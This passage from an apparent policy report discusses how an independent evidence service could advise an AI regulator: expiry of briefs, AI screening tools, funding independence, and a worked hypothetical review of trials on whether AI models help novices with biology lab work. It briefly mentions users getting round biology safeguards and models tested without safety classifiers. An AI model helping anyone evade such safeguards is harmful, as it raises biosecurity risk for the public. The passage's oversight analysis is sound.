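| Test and scoring | Academics' own test, first version; hints allowed |
| Events that would make the brief obsolete | New safeguards against this attack; an independent repeat without hints; a correction to either test |
| Expiry date | 12 April |

The dates of testing matter because a new publication can contain old results. In this example, they might also explain the dispute, since the developer tested the model before release and may have changed it afterwards.

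After the brief's expiry date of 12 April, the official should ask the service to check it before citing it, though it may still be correct. Three months may be too long for a narrow claim about one model, while a claim about method, such as that hints can inflate a score, might safely last for years.

If a brief were cancelled whenever a new version of a model appeared, a developer could avoid ever facing current evidence by releasing a slightly different version every month. A new version should instead prompt the service to check the brief, and the old result should stand until somebody shows that the relevant ability or safeguard has changed. The developer can usually show this most easily, because it knows what it altered.

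### How much work would updating take?

To see which choices determine the workload, suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a service writes 40 briefs a year and spends six working days on each, or 240 days in total. Something relevant to each brief happens every two months, such as a new model version or a corrected test. Checking whether the event matters takes half a day, and rewriting the brief takes three days. One event in four changes the brief's conclusion.

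| Policy | Briefs in force | Working days a year on updates |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite after every event; briefs expire after six months | 20 | 360 |
| Check after every event and rewrite if the conclusion changes; briefs expire after six months | 20 | 150 |
| Check after every event and rewrite if the conclusion changes; no expiry, three years after launch | 120 | 900 |

Rewriting briefs after every event would take more time than writing new ones. A rule for when to rewrite them reduces the updating to a manageable 150 days. But without expiry dates, the number of briefs in force grows every year, and after three years the service would need about four full-time people just for updates.

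The service could save even those 150 days by printing an expiry date on each brief instead of checking it. But on these assumptions, an event that changes a brief's conclusion happens every eight months on average. If such events occur at random, an unchecked brief has a 53% chance of being out of date after six months. To keep that chance below 10%, the typical limit in Wagner and colleagues' survey, the brief would have to expire in less than four weeks.

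Officials who receive revision notices every week will probably stop opening them, and a company can't plan around advice that keeps changing. The service could record small changes in a public log and write to past users only when a conclusion changes.

A small service might check only the briefs that officials have used in an open case. It could let the rest expire and start again if someone asks.

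### What AI tools add

Repeated searching and screening are tedious, so a service may want to use AI tools for some of this work. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a British programme that answers research questions for the Foreign Office, typically within one to two months. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers used AI tools on 19 of the programme's outputs, 15 of which were rapid reviews based on six days of research each.

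The pilot covered three types of tool: a general chat tool based on models such as GPT-4, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts data from them, and software for managing systematic reviews. The researchers fully assessed the review software on only one output.

The researchers judged the tools "ideal" for four of the 19 queries, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three. The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were learning about a topic and working out what the question meant, and less with writing or judging sources. The researchers' comments on speed were 44% positive and 6% negative, while their comments on quality were 22% positive and 28% negative.

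The research assistant's bias towards highly cited papers would matter more for AI safety than it did for K4DD. A month-old preprint about a new AI model has hardly any citations, so a tool with the same bias might rank it below older papers about models no longer in use.

These ratings provide little evidence about accuracy, because the researchers assessed their own experience and the pilot did not measure recall, the share of relevant studies that a search finds. For legal and confidentiality reasons, the researchers were also not allowed to upload documents to the tools, which probably made the tools less useful.

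The tools tested are also old. The pilot's working paper came out in May 2026, 13 months after testing ended, so under the proposed label its findings might have expired before publication. Avis and colleagues give an example of how quickly such findings go out of date. In 2023, Haman and Školník found that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed did not exist, and they advised researchers not to use it. Two years later, they found that ChatGPT with its Deep Research feature was very effective at identifying real papers, and they reversed their advice.

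OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro more recently compared AI with people at checking evidence. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers who reviewed the same 286 found 249. If the engineers were right, the agents' process caught at most 80% of the broken tasks among those flagged. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers identified more than twice as often.

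The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the number of broken tasks it missed is unknown. In a literature search, such misses would be the more serious error, because nobody reads the documents that a tool discards.

METR's November results are another reason to keep people in charge of appraisal. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring philosophy is quite different from judging a hacking test, but both depend on reasoning that a computer can't check automatically.

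An AI evidence service could measure a tool's recall on its own material. It would give the tool several questions for which people have already found all the relevant documents they could, then count how many of those documents the tool retrieves. If the tool found 36 of 40, its recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 96%. That might be good enough for a second screener, but not for replacing the only human screener. The service would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the underlying model.

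### METIUS and the Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative

Governments and charities are investing in larger systems of this kind. *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, describes METIUS, a project that combines AI with human expertise to produce evidence syntheses faster. The project has £11.5 million for five years from October 2025. Queen's University Belfast leads it, and its partners include University College London and the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews on social policy.

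METIUS is part of the Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative, an alliance of governments, research funders, evidence producers and more than 50 multilateral organisations. UKRI founded it with the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity. Funders have committed $126 million in total to living evidence synthesis.

UKRI lists education, crime and justice, climate and the environment, and international development as subjects for the project's first demonstrations, but not AI safety. The science department that houses the AI Security Institute is a co-funder, so a project on AI safety is conceivable. The announcement gives no error rates for METIUS's tools, and a regulator should ask for them before relying on the results.

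Britain's science minister, Lord Vallance, said in the announcement that policymakers often struggle to find information rather than lack evidence. That is probably true of education, where researchers have been running studies for decades, but it is less true of AI safety. A faster search would help the official find the preprint and everything written about it, but not an independent replication, because nobody has run one.

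### Reviewing a developer with its own model

Suppose the disputed preprint concerns an OpenAI model and the intermediary uses ChatGPT to summarise the evidence. The summary might be biased towards OpenAI, even if nobody at the company intended it. The intermediary's questions would also pass through the systems of the company under investigation, and could reveal what the regulator suspects. Avis and colleagues warn that some suppliers' terms let them use uploaded documents for other purposes. A campaign group that learned about the arrangement could reasonably question the brief's legitimacy, even if every sentence was correct.

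OpenAI's audits show how a conflict of interest can affect evidence even when no one invents a result. In February, the company examined problems that its own model often failed. This selection tends to reveal tests that wrongly reject the model's answers and miss tests that wrongly accept them. But OpenAI also published evidence that its GPT-5.2 model had seen some of the problems in training, which casts doubt on the company's own scores. The audits are still useful if a brief explains how the company chose what to check.

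Switching to another developer's model would solve only part of the problem, because a rival developer has an interest too and different models can make the same mistakes. In OpenAI's February tests, models from three companies had all been trained on material from the same coding test. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who worked separately.

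The intermediary could keep its questions private by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Such models lag some months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability, but a similar gap in general ability would probably matter little for sorting abstracts. The intermediary could also give its AI tool the same evidence twice, once with the developer's name and once with a competitor's, and see whether the assessment changes. This check takes a few minutes, but the tool might recognise a model from its test results even without the developer's name.

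The safest division of work is to let AI tools search for documents and check for corrections, while people judge the findings and write the brief. The brief should name the tool and its version. If the tool comes from the company under review, a person should also read a random sample of the documents the tool rejected.

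## Who pays the intermediary, and how can it stay independent?

Even if a company doesn't supply the intermediary's AI tools, it can influence the evidence a regulator sees by submitting its own evidence or paying the people who check everyone else's. Legal scholars call it information capture when someone gains influence over a regulator by controlling the volume, complexity or source of its information. A good intermediary makes this harder, but most of its likely funders have some interest in what it concludes.

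### Who sends evidence to American regulators?

Public comments on proposed US federal rules show who supplies evidence and what kind they supply. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used AI models to extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

At equal length, comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. A company trying to overwhelm officials with technical literature would presumably cite many sources, so Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

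They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, because an earlier study of public health consultations had found that pattern. Instead, 38 of the 779 commenters made 54.8% of all self-citations, and those 38 included 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. According to the paper's discussion, businesses nevertheless refer to their own research most often, but its own figures contradict this. About 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities.

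Preprints made up 41.9% of research citations, with no clear difference between types of commenter. An official who ignored preprints would lose much of the research that all types of commenter submit, but accepting every preprint would mean relying on many papers that no peer reviewer had checked.

These results weaken the simplest account of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with references, but they are poorer evidence against other accounts. Comparing comments of equal length removes differences in volume, but volume is one of the main ways to capture a regulator, and businesses submitted more comments than any other group. Counting citations also misses technical material that a company presents without a source, such as its own test results, and the study excluded supplementary attachments. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources at more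 than three times the rate businesses did, so some firms may leave arguments that need citations to their association.

Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied but could not measure what officials did with it. They cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies also reach officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, which an analysis of comments can't cover.

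The paper's description of civil society groups as honest brokers, in Pielke's sense, is doubtful. It is based on the groups citing many sources of every type, but a campaign group can cite 50 sources in support of one policy, and the data don't record which options a comment favoured. The concentration of self-citations is more useful to an intermediary, because it suggests checking how much of a brief's evidence comes from a single organisation, whether a company or a charity.

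### What each kind of funding leaves exposed

Money can affect an intermediary's work without anyone asking for a particular answer, because the staff know who will decide on the next grant.

| Funding | Who loses influence | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Government unit | Companies, as funders | Ministers and legislators, who set its budget and purpose |
| Compulsory industry levy | Any single company that might stop paying | The government that collects it, and companies that contest the rate |
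| Philanthropy | The regulator and the companies | The foundation, through its choice of what to fund |
| Voluntary pooled fund | The company under assessment, which can't pick its assessor | Contributors, who can act together or leave |
| Endowment | Donors, once they have paid | The founders, who choose the first board and the purpose |

A government unit doesn't need company money, but a new administration can redirect the unit. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) gives the example of the American AI institute, whose mission changed less than two years after its creation. He sees a similar decline in the renaming of its British counterpart, but this comparison is less convincing now that ministers have promised the British institute more money.

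A levy would make AI developers pay without letting any of them withdraw. The EU already charges the largest online platforms an annual fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to pay for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting those fees because the Commission had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. AI developers could bring similar cases, so a new service would need other funding for its first years.

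### Philanthropy and AVERI

Foundations pay for much of the independent research on AI, and some research groups depend heavily on one of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also the main funder of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies AI and security. The foundation has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. It can influence the evidence without interfering with any result, by paying for more studies of one risk than of another.

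The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has spread its funding more widely. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI developers. It is a think tank that plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a large auditing firm. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the money.

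Several of the donors still have an interest in AVERI's subject. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, writes standards that auditors could check companies against, so more auditing would probably help its business. Coefficient Giving and Fathom, the think tank that wants governments to authorise private verifiers, have also donated. So have current and former employees of leading AI companies, none of them executives. Brundage believes these employees want more accountability, which is plausible, but some may own shares in the companies that AVERI wants others to audit.

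Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also offered AVERI credits to use their models. An evidence intermediary could refuse such gifts fairly easily, because summarising documents takes much less computing than testing models.

These ties matter less for AVERI than they would for an intermediary. AVERI openly argues for audits, so readers expect its donors to favour them. If an official asked an intermediary whether audits reduce harm, having the same donors would be a much bigger problem.

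### A shared fund or an endowment

Companies could also pay for assessments without choosing the assessor. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, estimated at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie want to avoid a repeat of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

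They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran that fund, but company experts would sit on its advisory committee alongside independent ones, according to the forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Companies can therefore keep some influence even when somebody else handles the money. They could also stop contributing if they all disliked the same critical assessor, unless a law turned the fund into a compulsory levy.

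Wallsten would end the dependence on donors with a single endowment of $250 million, which would support an institute of about 14 resident scholars spending roughly $12 million a year. AI companies could provide the money but could never take it back, and they would get no board seats or veto. He would put the institute far from political capitals so that its scholars would spend less time cultivating officials.

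The scholars would study how companies and governments behave, for example whether developers' safety frameworks actually constrain them. They would also develop concepts for AI policy, as RAND researchers did for nuclear strategy. Wallsten argues that such work needs no access to proprietary models, which removes one source of company influence. But the institute could therefore do little about the disputed preprint, which concerns what one model can do.

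An endowment is less secure than it sounds. To pay out $12 million a year in today's prices indefinitely, a $250 million endowment would have to earn about 4.8% a year above inflation, which is optimistic. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, Wallsten's main model, envisaged an endowment of $300 million. Forty years later, the institute runs on $9 million to $11 million a year and often has a deficit. Wallsten's appendix recommends combining several sources of money.

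He also cites the irrevocable trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Meta put in $130 million at first and another $150 million in 2022. It can't take the money back, but a board that expects to need more has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Permanent funding can also keep a useless institute open. Wallsten wants outside reviews, and thinks the founders should revise or abandon the design if the research hasn't informed a single decision after five years. To abandon it, the trustees would have to vote to close their own institution.

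### The Health Effects Institute

Adding a second funder that wants the opposite result can also limit a funder's influence. The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded more than 45 years ago, funds and reviews research on air pollution. Its *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding as typically balanced between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's vehicle makers. The EPA has to defend its rules and the vehicle makers may want weaker ones, so each has a reason to object if the other tries to bias the research. The institute also has separate committees for research and for review. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists their members, all of whom worked at universities.

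The institute's best-known test came from a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993, Harvard researchers reported that residents of Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the six cities, were 26% more likely to die prematurely than residents of Portage, Wisconsin, the cleanest. That study and one by the American Cancer Society were the scientific basis for air pollution standards that the EPA set in 1997. Industry critics called the Harvard work "secret science" because it relied on confidential health data, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The school's *Prevailing winds* reports that Douglas Dockery, who led the study, told Congress that Harvard could not share the raw data because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

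Harvard and the American Cancer Society then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. Both agreed to open their data to analysts whom the institute would select by competition, according to its statement in congressional records (Health Effects Institute, 2013). This meant that neither the original researchers nor their critics would choose who checked the work.

From 1998 to 2000, a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa worked on the data. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* describes how the team first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers, then tested whether the findings held up under other statistical models. The team found a programming mistake that had dropped about 1% of the Harvard study's follow-up time, but it reproduced the 26% figure and confirmed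 the main findings of both studies. The participants' records stayed private.

The reanalysis gave critics a check they could not have carried out themselves, but it appeared three years after the standards and did not end the argument. The EPA is one of the institute's main funders, and Harvard Magazine (2018) reported that Scott Pruitt, then the agency's head, had again raised the complaint about secret science that the reanalysis had tried to settle.

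Joint funding does not protect an institute from cuts either. According to the American Thoracic Society, the Trump administration proposed closing the EPA's research office, one of the institute's listed sponsors, and cutting the agency's 2026 budget by $4.98 billion. The Senate version cut $479 million and included praise for the office's work.

An AI version of the institute would face extra difficulties. In the Harvard case, academics held the data and industry wanted it, but AI developers hold most of the data about their own models. Their trade secrets deserve less protection than a promise to patients, though they have good reason to keep working instructions for a cyber attack secret. Governments that hope to attract AI companies may also share the industry's interests, so government and industry funders could have the same bias. A two-year reanalysis of the preprint would probably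 reach the official after the model had left the market.

The idea of balanced funding is still worth copying, and a small service could probably afford it. AVERI's target is about $460,000 per employee per year, and Wallsten's budget is about $450,000. At those rates, a service with six staff would need roughly $2.7 million a year. An endowment earning 4% above inflation would need nearly $70 million to cover this, while a levy on ten large developers would cost each of them $270,000 a year.

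The best arrangement for the AI Office is probably a mix of public money and a levy, paid to an outside service under a contract of five years or more. No company could withdraw its funding, and the office couldn't quickly punish an unwelcome brief. The office could still decline to renew the contract, so a separate body should decide on renewal.

### Confidential data and its price

The official might be able to tell from the developer's test logs whether the company stopped testing too soon. The company could voluntarily give the logs to the intermediary, which would probably improve the brief. But a company that grants access can also set conditions. OpenAI, for example, required its approval before METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but an intermediary can't always count on that.

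Access can also make an intermediary dependent on the company. A service that publishes a critical brief may lose access to the next model's logs, and its staff will know this even if nobody threatens them. A competing service with friendlier briefs might get better data and look more authoritative. Wallsten avoids this problem by choosing questions that need no inside information, but an official who has to assess a particular model doesn't have that choice.

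Brundage wants auditors to have deep access to non-public information under secure conditions. He suggests they might hold sensitive discussions on company premises or use company laptops. His colleague Sean McGregor has developed BenchRisk, a method for rating the quality of AI tests. An auditor could apply it to a company's internal tests and publish the rating without revealing the data. This would protect secrets, but readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement.

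When the intermediary accepts voluntary access, it can agree on the terms with the company before it sees anything. For example, the company could remove passages only if they contain attack instructions, source code or personal data. The company would have two days to request removals, since the official has only two weeks. The brief would state how many passages were removed and why, and the official would receive the full version. If the company refuses these terms, the brief can report that the intermediary asked for the logs and did not get them.

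The AI Office has a better option, because it can demand documents by law. The intermediary could help write the request, and the official could then share the logs with named staff who have signed confidentiality agreements. The company would have no say over the wording of the brief and could not withhold future access. But a company under legal pressure may hand over exactly what the request names and explain nothing. The office also has its own duties to protect trade secrets, so the public version might still leave out important evidence.

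### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A contract can bar funders from choosing reviewers or seeing a draft before the official does. The regulator still has to choose the questions, because the service exists to answer them. But the regulator could ask only questions whose answers it expects to like. The service could publish every question once the case closes, including those it declined to answer. Outsiders might then notice a pattern, though perhaps too late to affect the decisions.

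A service could avoid depending on one foundation by limiting each donor to a quarter of its budget, but this would not help much if all the donors thought alike. Four foundations that worry mainly about catastrophic risk could fund a service whose staff never seriously considered that the preprint might exaggerate the danger. Four companies could produce the opposite bias. The brief can name the funder of each important source, so that officials know when two reports were funded by the same foundation. Some readers will use that information to dismiss good research, although a funder's interest is only a reason to check a finding.

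Personal ties are harder to limit than donations. The people who can judge an AI safety test often know one another, and many have worked for a developer or might like to. Koivula and Tlaie note that some former employees hold shares they can't yet sell, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they assessed. Staff and reviewers could declare shares, recent employers and current job talks, and stay out of cases where they have such ties. In such a small field, a strict rule would exclude many of the best-qualified people, so the service could let a former employee explain how a company's test works and leave the rating to somebody else.

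Declarations don't reveal assumptions that a whole professional circle shares. For the preprint, the service could pair an AI safety researcher with a cyber-security specialist who deals with real attacks every day and has no connection to AI safety. The specialist might see that the academics' hints were unrealistic, or that real attackers often have such hints. But a newcomer can misread the test, and whoever picks the pair can influence the result.

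Koivula and Tlaie recommend moving assessors to a different company after a set period. This limits friendly relations between assessors and company staff, but each assessor then has to learn how the new developer's tests work. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, but in a team of six, everyone could probably guess who had complained.

None of these measures shows whether the briefs are biased. To test that, an outside team could redo a random sample of briefs each year without knowing who had funded the service, and record whether each mistake favoured the developer or its critics. Suppose the team found 12 mistakes over several years and ten of them favoured developers. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. With four mistakes, all favouring developers, the figure would be 12.5%, which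 is weak evidence of bias. A small, careful service might therefore need many years to produce enough mistakes for the test. Checkers from the same professional circle as the service's staff could also miss mistakes they would have made themselves.

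## What would an AI safety evidence service do with one real request?

Suppose the AI Office has contracted an independent evidence service. On Monday 7 December 2026, an official asks it whether access to current AI models materially helps novices with biological laboratory work. The official wants an answer by Friday 18 December, which gives the service ten working days. This request is hypothetical, but the studies described here are real. The best of them reported no significant difference between novices with and without AI, and it used models that companies have since replaced.

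### Days 1 and 2: settling the question

One of the service's analysts phones the official on the first morning to ask whether "novices" includes biology students or only people who have never worked in a laboratory. The distinction matters because, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do. They can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The official chooses people with almost no laboratory experience.

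"Current models" is ambiguous too, because developers block some biology questions and change what they block. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. The official might therefore learn little about the model in September from a July test of the public version. The official wants to know about models both with and without safeguards, since some users will try to get round the safeguards.

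Before looking at any results, the analyst and the official agree to define "materially" as a doubling of the share of novices who complete the work.

Last comes the legal decision. The official is considering whether to send developers an information request or to go further and open an evaluation. By the end of the second day, they have agreed on this question:

> Do AI models released in 2026 at least double the share of people with almost no laboratory experience who can complete biological laboratory work, compared with internet searches alone?

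### Days 3 to 5: the central trial

Two analysts search preprint servers, system cards, research institutes' websites and blogs. They also check the registries where researchers describe trials in advance, because a registered trial without results may still be under way. They find one large randomised trial in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer.

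Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants in both groups had eight weeks to attempt five tasks, working in a four-hour session each working day. Three tasks formed a core sequence that represented the main laboratory work in producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

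The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The trial is therefore better evidence about models without safeguards than about the versions the public could use.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
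| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Completed a typical task (estimate from all five) | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two P values come from one-sided tests, which can only detect a benefit from AI. The more common two-sided test would roughly double them. The result for regular attenders also leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the analysts give more weight to the result for everyone.

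During the trial, the AI group came to think AI was less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. People who used AI more did no better at the cell culture task. However, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so some of them may not have used AI as effectively as they could have.

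The analysts also record who funded the study. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, were among the funders, and both had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the study's design.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had completed it, that group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

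The trial had fewer successes than its planners or outside forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The forecasts, as cited by Hong and colleagues, were lower, at 12% and 27%. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success.

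The 95% interval for the core sequence is also wide, ranging from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. That range includes the official's threshold of a doubling, so the trial doesn't settle the official's question, even for the 2025 models. It does make a huge effect unlikely, because 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% success rate is only about 17%.

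Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave the estimate of 1.42 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at least a little. They did this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar estimates. The estimate's upper limit is 2.62, the same as for the core sequence, so the two results are easy to confuse.

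The AI group also got further within the tasks. It had a higher success rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. This is useful evidence that AI helped people make progress, but it doesn't show that more of them would have finished with extra time.

None of these figures measures how much AI increases the danger of an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants also did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project.

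### Days 5 to 7: newer evidence

A second study appears to contradict the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison.

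But both results can be true, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. The study also used 2025 models, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems, alternating between AI and the internet. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available, even on tasks that involved no laboratory work.

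The most important later finding is that many of the AI group's failures on one of the trial's core tasks came from bad planning, often after bad advice from AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial published on 6 November, examined the group's conversations and notebooks for this task, which began with planning on a computer and continued with hands-on work. Originally, 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

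Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it isn't enough to estimate how large. The 29 people with workable plans may also have been better than average in the laboratory. A model that gives the right answer to an old question may still fail to help a novice who doesn't know what to ask next.

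Developers' claims about newer models are often about users other than novices. In June, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This doesn't conflict with the trial, because well-resourced groups are not novices. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 is closer to the official's question, though that model is less capable than Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic considers, with some uncertainty, that the model gives only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop chemical or biological weapons.

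Anthropic has also said that older models such as Claude Opus 4, which the AI group could use, could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, the company thinks its newer models can. Anthropic has mixed motives for this claim, since the claim advertises the models' ability but also invites regulation.

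Another developer, Reflection, did test novices. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of how well they could plan work related to a biological weapon. The trial compared Reflection's model with a rival AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. That is a sensible way to judge whether releasing one more model adds to the danger, but it can't show whether AI helps at all. The trial included no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, so the official could ask for the results.

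Other recent evidence comes from testing models on their own, without novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model predicted experimental results and carried out simulated laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks on interpreting routine laboratory data. SecureBio, an outside assessor, reported that a pre-release model beat every expert on a virology test.

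These scores suggest that the models know more than they did in 2025, but scores before the trial also suggested that models were improving, and experts then overestimated how much AI would help. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative. They also find that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risks. An intermediary therefore shouldn't dismiss the scores altogether.

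The analysts find no published trial in which novices used 2026 models in a physical laboratory.

### Days 8 to 10: the brief

The analysts send a draft to two outside reviewers on the eighth day, a statistician who works on trials and a biologist with long experience of teaching beginners. They correct it on the ninth and deliver this version on the tenth:

> This is version 1.0, dated 18 December 2026. Please check with us before citing it after 18 March 2027. We don't know whether 2026 models at least double the share of novices who can complete biological laboratory work. No published trial has tested this. In the best trial of 2025 models, 5% of novices completed the core work with AI and 7% with the internet alone, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. A later analysis of the same data suggests that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task,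 though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.7 and 2.6. We have moderate confidence that 2025 models did not make a very large difference. We give no rating for 2026 models because the evidence is too indirect. Specialists disagree about how far the novices' lack of practical skill explains the result, and how far the AI's mistakes do. The AI models in the trial are now outdated. Newer ones make fewer of the same mistakes, and developers say they are more capable. Our answer could change with a trial of 2026 models involving 500 to 600 novices, or with unpublished company trials, which the office could request. An AI industry body helped to fund the main trial.

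The figure of 500 to 600 people assumes that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed again and that researchers would use a one-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A smaller trial could detect a bigger effect. METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find, and about 150 participants would probably be enough to detect that. Researchers could also get more information from each participant by allowing more time or measuring progress step by step.

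This evidence gives the official a good reason to ask developers for any trials they have run with novices. It doesn't establish that a particular model is dangerous or that a developer has broken a duty.

### What the service should refuse to say

The official may well reply, "So is it safe?" The service should decline to say, because the answer depends on how much risk people should accept. It should also decline to use the trial to estimate the probability of an attack, because the researchers didn't study whether anyone wants to carry one out, or whether a person without Active Site's laboratory could get the materials.

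The brief also shouldn't describe which laboratory steps AI helps with most, what the models got wrong or how newer models get it right. Some of this is already public, but a short, clear summary would be easier to misuse than the original papers. The official doesn't need these details to send an information request. If the office later opens an evaluation, the service could discuss them with cleared staff in person.

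The service should also refuse to shorten the answer to "AI does not help novices", even if the official has space for only one line. It could instead write "No trial has tested current models, and the trial of older ones was too small to rule out a doubling".

### Inside the regulator, outside it or on call?

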